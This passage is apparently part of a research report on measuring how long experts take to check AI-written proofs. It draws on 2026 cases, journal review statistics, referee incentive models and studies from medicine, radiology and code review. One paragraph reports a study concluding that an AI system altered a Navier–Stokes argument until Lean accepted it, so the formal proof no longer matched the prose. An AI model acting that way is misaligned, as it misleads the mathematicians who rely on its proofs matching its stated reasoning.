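Litt gives the clearest account of checking a proof. Two OpenAI researchers asked Litt to check it because Litt knew some of the number theory involved, and Litt writes that it "did not take long" to be convinced. Litt then spent a good part of the following weekend on possible improvements, and a log of checking time would have to exclude that work.

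At least one of the nine authors did not check the proof in detail. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it closely. He had seen how colleagues who understood it reacted, and would have recommended it to the *Annals* if asked for a quick opinion. Counting nine full checks would therefore give the wrong average time per check.

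The simplified proof also differs from the one the model wrote. People first used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the model's exposition, and the companion paper then simplified the mathematics. For example, the model's argument had to control many prime numbers at once, but Will Sawin noticed after reading it that one prime was enough. The complete proof now takes about four pages. Victor Wang, another coauthor, thought this made checking relatively smooth, and that with a longer argument "participants may have been less willing to invest time". If Wang is right, some long proofs are missing from the record of slow checks because nobody checks them.

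Gowers also describes a measure of a proof's difficulty that does not depend on how the model wrote it up. If the shortest list of hints that lets an expert reconstruct the proof is *k* bits long, and the reconstruction then takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. Here 2ᵏ is the number of possible lists the expert would otherwise have to try. For the unit distance problem, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. A score like this could supply the difficulty term in the regression, but experts would have to spend time reconstructing proofs to estimate it.

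### A release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarized their status four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

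The error rate is unknown because nobody counted how many of the 722 manuscripts people had read by the time of those 17 corrections. It would be about 2% if they had read all 722, and 17% if they had read only 100.

About 216 of the problems had no certificate and still needed checking. If a specialist spent one 40-hour week on each, the total would be over 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. According to Leech and colleagues, the model took about three hours per result.

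Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cared about at least 13 of the problems, told Proofs and Prompts for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that checking and digesting their proofs would take "months of work". He made this forecast after only glancing at the manuscripts, and it includes time to understand the proofs as well as check them. Wilton also complained that OpenAI does not submit its results to journals. DeMillo and Lipton likewise distinguish posting a result from submitting it for mathematicians to vet. When a company only posts a proof, no editor has to find a referee, and there may be no report showing that anyone read it.

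Some of the manuscripts also depend on each other. One 62-page paper shows that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A referee could check all 62 pages, find no errors, and still not know whether the theorem was true. A study would need to decide in advance whether time spent checking the other two papers counts towards this one.

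The closest thing to a stated checking time is Henry Yuen's guess about another OpenAI proof, which builds on one of Yuen's papers. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that checking all the calculations might take "an afternoon". Yuen had not yet checked them, and few readers would know the problem as well.

### A formal theorem that was too weak

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five experts agreed to check it. Their chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem.

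The committee did not have to follow every step, because OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

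On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean proof with the prose. Two days later, Lausson reported on the French site Numerama that a further 1,147 pages would have to wait (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The Lean proof came out on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

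By 25 November the committee had accepted the first submission and released everything else it held, warning that it had not assessed the rest. The unassessed material probably included the 1,147 pages. At an hour a page, the five members, sharing the work, would have needed almost six weeks of full-time reading to get through them.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, was a Lean library of 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

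The certification rested on four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). They were whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than another, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

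Computers answered the last three questions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules finished compiling at 16:43:21 UTC on the day of release. One independent checker accepted the full proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. The communities' statement gives no comparable figure for the time people spent.

People had already answered the first question, because the hypothesis was in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before Alpöge's proof appeared. Much of the human checking for the most famous proof of the year was therefore done before the proof existed.

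| Proof | People checking | Calendar time | Material | Hours stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (1998) | 12 referees | about 4 years, without a full verdict | 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of programs and data | none |
| Unit distance (May 2026) | some of nine mathematicians | not stated | a short paper, later about 4 pages | none |
| 372 problems (October 2026) | anyone willing | still under way after 4 days | 722 manuscripts | none |
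| Yang–Mills (October 2026) | 5 experts | up to 30 days from the announcement | a Lean proof; 1,147 further pages | none |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | dozens, running software | 1 day | 17 million lines of Lean | none |

### Why the cases do not form a series

Calendar time fell from four years for Kepler to one day for Riemann, even as the proofs became far larger. The Kepler figure includes all the weeks the referees spent on other things, and the Riemann figure measures how fast volunteers could run software, so the drop doesn't show that checking became much quicker.

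Fame shortens the calendar time further because more people start at once. If a check takes 120 hours, one referee who spends 6 hours a week on it needs 20 weeks. Twelve referees who divide the proof between them and work on nothing else could finish in two days. The total checking time is still 120 hours, or slightly more because they have to confer.

Famous results also attract unusually good readers. Besides Gowers, the unit distance group included Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal two months later. OpenAI had picked Litt for his knowledge of a specific construction. A journal editor with an AI-written proof of a minor result would be lucky to find one such reader. Having the same expert time several famous checks would help separate the reader effect from the generation effect, but no mathematician is known to have timed more than one.

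Less prominent proofs may go unread, even when they concern the same problem. Other people sent the Yang–Mills committee their own work on the theory, and the committee said it would review submissions as time permitted but could not promise to review them all. A record of completed checks would not include any it turned away.

Failed proofs are missing as well. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If OpenAI's staff spent time rejecting some of the other attempts, a fair average would include those hours.

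The earliest successes may also have been unusually easy to check. Litt compares the unit distance proof with well-known open problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and thinks such problems are rare. Gowers suggests that AI has an advantage when a proof needs few hints. If models solve these problems first and later solve ones that need long new theories, checking times will rise with each generation of models because the problems have changed.

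### What a formal proof leaves for people to do

Checking time includes following the steps of a prose proof and confirming that a formal proof proves the intended statement, since both end in a verdict on correctness. However, the two tasks may take longer for different reasons.

The time needed to check a prose proof tends to grow with its length and depth, while the time for a formal proof depends largely on whether someone has already written the definitions. Mathlib had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the community certified 17 million lines in a day. The Yang–Mills committee took weeks to work out what would count as constructing the theory. One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page paper about the zeros of the zeta function, the function that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Its nine-line formal statement uses Mathlib's definition, so someone who trusts Lean can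 confirm what the paper proves by reading only that statement.

Checking time per line is a poor measure of how much work experts do on a formal proof. On 25 November, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both versions, and the statement that people had to vet was the same in both. Their hours per line could therefore have risen more than 200-fold even if they spent no more time vetting the statement.

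Formalizing a proof used to add hours of human work to checking it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal version of one of his own theorems to make sure the proof was correct. A large group of mathematicians finished it in July 2022, over 19 months later (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). AI can now write the Lean code, which can remove most of that labour. If a team averaged checking times for prose and formal proofs together, the average could fall steeply between two model generations even if prose proofs were becoming harder to check.

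Checking time can fall without anyone understanding the proofs better. KIberblick noted the day after the certification that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, called the road to rigorous human understanding "arduous" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Its prize rules require broad acceptance as well as correctness. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

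Mathematicians will probably spend thousands of hours studying the Riemann proof after it has been verified. Those hours are not checking time, though records of reading time might not show the difference. Researchers would have to ask people why they were reading. Otherwise, the Riemann proof could appear to be the hardest proof of 2026 to check, when it is actually the best verified.

A formal proof also does not guarantee that the prose version is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between finding any Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem and faithfully translating the written argument step by step, two tasks that people often confuse. An AI system can complete the first by changing the argument until Lean accepts it. They conclude that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how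 fluids flow, so the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than any computational problem. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of actual papers go wrong. The Navier–Stokes example is more useful here. If Lean has verified the theorem but the prose contains a fatal gap, a referee who accepts the paper has missed an error in the written proof, even though the theorem is true. A study has to decide whether to count such cases, which matter little for the safety of later results that cite the theorem but a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse the method.

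### The proofs left for people

As more results come with Lean certificates, people will do most of their line-by-line checking on those without them. That can change the average checking time even if proofs get no harder or easier to read.

Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, half of which take 4 hours to check and half 12, for an average of 8 hours. Certificates then remove 42 of them, the same share as in OpenAI's October release. If all 42 were quick proofs, the average for the other 58 would be 10.9 hours, 36% higher than before. If all 42 were slow ones, the average would be 5.1 hours, 36% lower.

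Formalisation could leave people with quicker or slower checks. Companies have good reason to formalise their most impressive results, which are often long and deep, and this would leave people with quicker checks. But proofs in subjects with few definitions in Mathlib are harder to formalise, so people might have to check those themselves, including any that are slow to read. The share of certified proofs can also change from one release to the next. OpenAI certified all ten of its August results, but only 42% of the much larger October set.

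Certificates also raise the share of flawed proofs among those left for readers to check. Suppose 10 of the 100 proofs are of false theorems. If the formal statements are right, none of those 10 can get a certificate, so the share of false theorems rises from 10% to 17% among the 58 proofs without one. A larger share of checks would then end early in a rejection, which would lower the average checking time, and referees might be more alert to errors.

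A research team could avoid this selection by drawing a random sample of manuscripts on the day of release and timing readers as they checked each written proof, whether or not it had a certificate. The readers should not know which proofs Lean had verified, because they might check those less carefully. The team would know from the certificates which theorems were true, but a reader who rejected a step might still be right about the written proof if Lean had verified the theorem by another route.

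## Referees' incentives and what journal records show

Journals were recording review times long before AI could write proofs. Many print the date a paper arrived and the date the editors accepted it, so anyone can calculate the time between them for thousands of papers. But referees spend only a small part of that time reading.

### From submission to decision

*What happens when you send your paper to a journal* (Deal, 2026), by a former editor-in-chief of a linguistics journal, describes the stages of peer review, and mathematics journals follow much the same order. The editors first decide whether the paper suits the journal, then choose referees. When the reports arrive, the editors publish the paper, reject it or ask for revisions, and a revised version may go back to the referees.

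*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes much of the delay as "pure overhead". Editors search for referees, referees put off the work, papers go through repeated revisions, and accepted papers then wait for production. Mathematics is among the slow fields. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026) cites an average of 13 weeks across academic fields for the first round alone, including the search for reviewers, the reading and the editor's decision.

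Records from other fields show that much of the delay has nothing to do with reading. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* analysed 4,865 submissions to a machine-learning journal. The median paper waited 45.2 days for a decision after its third review arrived, compared with the journal's stated window of 35 days. In economics, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog found that papers near the median spent about a year with editors and referees and another year with their authors. Differences in how long authors took explained more than half of the variation in total time, and differences among editors explained about a quarter.

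### The American Mathematical Society's figures

The American Mathematical Society publishes an annual report on journal backlogs in its magazine, the *Notices*. The 2025 report appeared in the October 2026 issue. Goldman (2026), a research director at CNRS, the French national research organisation, quotes four of its medians in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*

| Journal | Median months from submission to acceptance |
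|---|---|
| *Advances in Mathematics* | 12.2 |
| *Analysis & PDE* | 14.4 |
| *Algebra & Number Theory* | 16.4 |
| *Annals of Applied Probability* | 17.0 |

Even a large change in checking time could be hard to see in these medians. Suppose a referee for *Advances in Mathematics* used to need 20 hours for a paper and now needs 40. If the referee works on it full time, the extra 20 hours add half a week to the 12.2-month median, or about 1%. At four hours a week, they add five weeks, or about 9%.

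Editors can change the recorded time to acceptance by more than five weeks without affecting referees' reading. According to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS*, the society reorganised the editing of two of its journals. At one of them, the time from submission to acceptance fell from 321 days in 2023 to 265 in 2025. That 56-day drop would have more than hidden the extra five weeks of checking.

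One year's medians can't show a trend, and nobody seems to have combined the American society's reports into a series. In November, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested downloading the past decade of reports and building a series for each journal. This would be useful, but times to acceptance leave out every paper that the journals reject. *Analysis of temporal characteristics of the editorial processing in scientific periodicals* (2010) notes that information about rejected papers is usually not public. Communications in Mathematics publishes its statistics. In 2025 it accepted 23 papers and rejected 64, and its median of 102 days to acceptance doesn't include the rejected ones. A flood of false AI-written proofs that referees caught would affect such a median only by delaying the accepted papers.

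The figures also come out too late to give an early warning. At the median pace, a paper submitted in August 2026 would wait until August 2027 for acceptance at *Advances in Mathematics* and until January 2028 at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. If the society keeps to its schedule, it will publish the 2027 figures in October 2028. By then, four more generations of models will have appeared, at one every six months.

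A review may take months and involve almost no checking. On SciRev, a website where authors rate journals, one mathematician complains of waiting ten months for *Advances in Mathematics* to reject a paper based on a few sentences calling it "rather technical". Editors of another mathematics journal took 20.6 weeks to reject a paper and sent no referee's report. These are complaints from disappointed authors, so they don't show how common such cases are.

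### What makes a referee stop

Even if journals recorded hours as well as dates, the hours would depend on how much effort referees chose to make. Most referees are unpaid. Craven calls the work generally thankless and says that mathematicians do it because they want others to referee their papers in return. Authors usually don't know who refereed their papers, though the referees know who the authors are. The American Mathematical Society's journals work this way, according to a statement reproduced by LetPub, an editing company. Referees therefore get little public credit for careful work or blame for careless work.

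The simple model of checking time can show how these incentives affect the hours. Suppose a referee starts out believing that a proof has a fatal flaw with probability *q*, and thinks that catching one is worth *V* hours of their own research. As the hours pass and no flaw turns up, the referee grows more confident in the proof. The referee stops when the expected benefit of another hour is less than the hour it costs. If *τ* is again the average time needed to find the flaw, this happens after

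*t* = *τ* × ln[*q*/(1 − *q*) × (*V* − *τ*)/*τ*]

hours. With *q* = 50%, *V* = 17 and *τ* = 2, all invented, the referee gives up after just over 4 hours. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Hours before giving up | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 13% |
| Flaws are better hidden (*τ* = 4) | 4.7 | 31% |
| Flaws are much better hidden (*τ* = 6) | 3.6 | 55% |
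| The referee trusts the author (*q* = 20%) | 1.3 | 53% |
| The claim is famous (*V* = 34) | 5.5 | 6% |
| Each hour costs the referee twice as much | 2.4 | 31% |

As flaws become harder to find, the referee spends more time checking at first, then less, because another hour eventually has too little chance of finding anything to be worthwhile. At *τ* = 8.5, the referee would refuse the paper. A team that measured only the first and third rows would see checking time fall by about 10% while the share of missed flaws quadrupled. Real referees don't calculate like this, but someone who expects to get nowhere with a proof could easily behave similarly.

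Trust also shortens checks. According to Data & Society, a research institute, arXiv's moderators used to need only one look at most submissions because they knew the authors and the current arguments in the field. This works less well for AI-written papers, because the abstract and individual paragraphs can look reasonable when the paper as a whole is badly wrong. A referee who trusts a well-known author faces the same problem if the author had an AI write the proof.

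Payment can lengthen or shorten checks, depending on whether referees are paid by the hour or by the report. If an hourly fee covers half of what an hour costs the referee, it has the same effect as doubling *V*, and the referee reads for 5.5 hours instead of 4. A fixed fee per report has the opposite effect when there is another paper to review, because every extra hour delays the next fee. If that doubles the cost of an hour, the referee stops after 2.4 hours. First Proof gave its referees research funding for attending a meeting of fixed length, so we can learn little from it about either arrangement.

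Refusals change who referees a paper. Communications in Mathematics sent 334 review requests for 96 articles in 2025. With two referees per article, 192 requests would have succeeded and over 40% would have failed. The failure rate would be higher if editors rejected some articles without review, and lower if some went to more than two referees. Craven says that editors who don't know a field well do a quick search for people who have published in it. This can lead them to someone who has published AI-written papers but is not an expert. Such a referee might take longer because the material is new, or finish quickly because they don't see what needs checking.

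Referees and editors can also reject a paper without deciding whether its proof is correct. One referee did this by finding a paper too technical for *Advances in Mathematics*, and another author on SciRev reports that a journal rejected a paper for lack of space after a positive report. Badly written AI proofs give referees another reason to reject papers this way. A referee may be right to send back an unreadable paper after half an hour, but including that half hour in the average checking time will make checking look easier.

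Goldman, who thinks mathematics no longer needs journals, says that even before AI, many reviewers skimmed the introduction and wrote a hasty report, often after putting the paper aside for months or years. This is one mathematician's opinion in a polemic, but the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed also said that referees seldom read line by line. If so, many referees could cut their checking further without anyone noticing.

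### More papers, and more of them using AI

The number of papers is growing faster than it used to. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took about eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

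arXiv introduced its limit of two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, adds that nobody may have more than three submissions active at once and that rejected papers count toward the limit. The limit applies to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), who writes the blog In the Dark, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

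The preprint server's author cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Growth may have slowed, but one month of data is too little to tell, and the figures cover all subjects.

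Limiting arXiv submissions doesn't directly reduce the work of journal referees, since authors can send a paper to a journal without posting it. Craven thinks journals can't handle a 50% increase in submissions and that arXiv could receive more than twice as many mathematics papers in January 2027 as a year earlier. One of arXiv's penalties may add to referees' work. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, authors who clearly failed to check AI output face a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept each new paper before they can post it.

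The number of math preprints that acknowledge AI use has risen even faster than the total number of papers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Of the 6,307 mathematics papers that arXiv received that month, these August shares would be about 1,600 and 380 papers.

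These counts depend on authors' willingness to disclose AI use. *Fear of stigma blamed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found disclosures of AI writing tools in only 76 of more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023. About one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using such tools disclosed it. Mathematicians may be more open, and their habits may be changing. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, describes opening every new paper in two arXiv categories during one week of September to look for AI statements. De Bie also wanted to remind some authors of their duty to report their methods. If such reminders work, disclosures will rise even if authors use AI no more than before.

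Incomplete disclosure would distort a comparison of checking times for human-written and AI-written proofs. Suppose AI-written proofs take 6 hours to check and human-written ones take 4. If 40% of papers contain AI-written proofs but authors disclose this in only half of them, the papers without a disclosure will average 4.5 hours, and the measured difference will be 1.5 hours instead of 2. If more authors disclose their use of AI the following year, the difference will grow even if checking times stay the same.

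### When authors and referees both use AI

Authors may be using AI to remove errors before referees see them, which is how Gehrunger explained the recent drop in major errors in arXiv papers. The study used GPT-6.1 Sol, verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Proofs and Prompts shows that minor errors became rarer too.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
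|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The drop in major errors rests on few papers, with 39 in the earlier group and two in the later one. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of finding two or fewer in the later group would be about one in fifty. Minor errors give firmer evidence of a change, since the model found them in 200 of the earlier papers and 22 of the later ones. But the counts don't show whether authors' AI checks caused the change.

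A search for counterexamples also misses an important kind of error, a broken proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. A referee would have to find the flaw by reading the argument. Authors usually post papers on arXiv before a journal has refereed them, so the comparison is better evidence of what referees will receive than of what they miss.

If the fall in the share of flawed proofs from 5.95% to 1.46% is real, it would raise the average checking time by about 3% in the earlier example, where a correct proof takes 4 hours to check and a flawed one takes 1.5. That is too small to hide a large change in difficulty or be mistaken for one.

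Referees' own use of AI could have a much larger effect. Goldman now trusts an AI audit of a paper more than a human audit, including Goldman's own. Goldman will no longer spend hours on tedious checking, especially for journals that forbid referees to use AI. If other referees agree, these bans could lead them to refuse reviews instead of reading more carefully.

AI help can make a check both shorter and more accurate, as the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* reported when they received AI summaries. Suppose a referee runs a program that catches 85% of flawed proofs, as the program by Kong and colleagues did on its test set, and then reads for 1 hour instead of 4. With *τ* = 2, the referee's reading misses 61% of flaws instead of 14%. But if the flaws the program misses are no harder for a person to find, only 9% get past both the program and the referee.

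The benefit of a referee's AI check disappears if the author has already run the same program and repaired every flaw it found. A referee who still reads for only an hour then misses 61% of the remaining flaws, compared with 14% for one who reads for four hours. The referee's log records one hour whether or not the author ran the program first, so an editor can't tell from it whether the AI check replaced some of the reading or merely repeated the author's check.

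Journals could look for errors that referees missed by checking papers after accepting them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker based on GPT-5 and used it to look for mistakes in published AI research papers. A mathematics journal would need a different program from the one its authors and referees had used, and experts to confirm the errors it reported.

### What editors could record

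Editors already have some of the information needed to adjust checking times for incentives, because they know whom they invited, who refused, what they paid and which referee wrote each report. They could also ask referees how many hours they spent, whether they used AI, whether they knew the author, and whether they rejected the proof as false or for another reason. If the same referees worked under different conditions, researchers could estimate how much payment or AI help changed their hours. They could also leave rejections for poor exposition out of the average checking time and report them separately.

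Effort that referees don't report or may not notice is harder to correct for. A referee may trust a model's reputation, rely too much on an AI audit, give up early on a difficult proof or hurry because the queue is long. All of these reduce checking time and increase missed errors, so they could hide overload. A famous result or an hourly fee is more likely to cause a false alarm, because it increases checking time.

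Editors could uncover some of the hidden effort by asking referees which pages they checked line by line. Suppose a referee checks all 30 pages of a paper at 12 minutes a page, which takes 6 hours. A year later, the same referee spends 5 hours on a similar 30-page paper, checking only 15 pages at 20 minutes each. Total checking time has fallen by 17%, but each checked page took 67% longer and half the paper went unchecked.

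## Testing whether checking time predicts missed errors

Testing whether checking time changes before readers start to miss more errors requires recording both checking time and missed errors for the same readers over several model generations. Nobody seems to have published such a record for experts checking AI-written proofs, even for one generation. *The Open Proof Corpus* comes closest, because its schedule and double grading allow rough estimates of checking time and missed errors. Better evidence comes from human-written mathematics and from medicine, radiology and software.

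### Mathematicians who disagree about the same proof

Experts can disagree about what counts as an error. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and their answers differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Across the whole group, the mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because a reader who rejects a proof can point to a flaw, while one who accepts it has only failed to find any.

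Weber and Czocher (2019) found more agreement in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*. They showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who largely agreed about the more typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. AI-written prose proofs look typical, so experts may agree about most of them. But the calculus argument was elementary too, and people still disagreed about it. A study of missed errors should therefore use only flaws that a panel has agreed are fatal, or some of the "misses" will be differences of opinion.

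Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study recorded both reading times and verdicts, but its proofs were short and not written by AI. The studies that use AI-written mathematics tested other kinds of readers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gave everyday users 17 AI answers to judge, some with an explanation, in a session of 45 to 50 minutes, or a little under three minutes per answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people with at least some university education looked for nine kinds of error in AI reasoning. Neither task is much like refereeing a research paper. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) asked people to rate their own ability to verify answers, and suggested that future studies test this ability with deliberately wrong AI solutions.

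### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers have to plant errors because real ones may be too rare for them to measure how often readers miss errors. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician who read all 100 would spend most of the day confirming good work and could easily miss the one bad paper. A researcher measuring how often readers miss such papers would get one data point a day.

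Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers since the 1990s. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. The results of reviewers who didn't know they were in a study did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who did. This is encouraging for an experiment on proof checkers, who would have to know they were being studied.

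Hiding the authors' names did not change how many weaknesses the reviewers found either, but it roughly halved the odds that they would recommend rejection. If hiding a model's name has a similar effect, researchers who looked only at verdicts could mistake that effect for a change in readers' ability to find errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recorded reviewing time as well as errors, so their trial is the closest existing match to the test the proposal needs. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, agreed to take part. They received up to three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, a second received a package to study at home, and a third received no training.

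On the second paper, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors on average, 39% and 47% more than the untrained group's 2.13. The three groups' review times did not differ significantly, so anyone who had only the time logs would have concluded that they were reviewing equally well.

All three groups then spent less time on the third paper than on either of the first two, but their accuracy did not fall. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers. The third paper's errors may have been easier to find, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers had improved. But it is a second case in which time spent reviewing was a poor predictor of missed errors.

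The trial also shows problems with using planted errors. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed, 2.11 against 2.67. If the weakest readers also leave a study of proofs, the average miss rate will fall between rounds even if nobody improves. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, so planting only one error in each proof would be better. Others found online that the papers came from published articles, and some of them looked harder because they guessed that errors had been planted.

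Reviewers' accuracy can change a good deal while their hours stay the same, and this applies to mathematics too, although the miss rates do not. The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors, but a reviewer can reject a badly designed trial after finding two flaws out of nine, whereas a referee may have to find the only flaw in a proof.

### Reading speed and missed findings in radiology

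Radiologists search long stretches of normal material for something that may not be there, and hospital computers record when they finish each report. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) used these records to study 5,191 bowel scans in which seven radiologists at two hospitals had looked for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

The researchers could not count missed polyps directly, because they had follow-up results only for patients whose scans had looked abnormal. Instead, they compared how often radiologists found polyps in scans they read earlier and later in the day. Both hospitals normally read scans by date, so the fifth patient of the day should have been about as likely to have a polyp as the first. Radiologists found confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the scans they read first and 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. This drop of about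 40% probably means they missed more polyps in the later scans.

At one hospital, the average reading time also fell over the day, from 19.9 minutes to 16.4. At the other, the time spent on scans that looked normal did not change, even though detection declined similarly at both hospitals, so reading times there gave no warning of the misses. This is probably the most worrying result from outside mathematics for supporters of the proposal.

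Radiologists who read more slowly than their colleagues found more polyps, but each 16% increase in reading time went with only a 1% increase in detection. The comparison is between seven different radiologists, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them slowed down.

Other radiology studies disagree about whether speed matters. In *speed versus interpretation accuracy* (2019), Muroff and Berlin concluded that nobody had established a credible relationship between the two. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that they found many of the published articles relied on few radiologists and few scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which CT scans with reporting errors took 25.8 minutes to read and control scans took 25.0. But only 27 CT scans had errors, and reading times varied widely.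 If there were also 27 controls, the comparison could reliably have detected only differences of about 12 minutes or more, roughly half the average reading time.

The number of scans may be a better warning than the time per scan. According to AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*, radiologists averaged 46.6 scans on shifts when they made errors and 34.1 on shifts when they didn't. Part of that gap would exist even if workload had no effect, because more scans mean more chances to make at least one error. The decline over the day in Obaro's study is stronger evidence because that study compares individual scans.

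Reading time can also fall without a significant change in accuracy, as in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, where AI help cut the median reading time from 6 seconds to 3.

Radiologists know what a polyp looks like and finish in minutes, so these figures are no guide to how many hours it takes to check a proof. The effect of a long working day is more likely to apply to proofs, because referees also lose concentration. Obaro's method would be useful here too. If organisers gave each referee five proofs in random order, a drop in confirmed errors from the first proof to the fifth would suggest that the referee was missing more, without anyone having to plant errors. The method can't compare model generations, though, because a newer model may make fewer errors.

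### Review of AI-written code

Software companies have already had the rise in volume that mathematicians fear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed, and ten months later they had done so. The share of changes the company later had to undo did not rise.

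Human review became much thinner over the same period.

| | Before the rise | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | about 2 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
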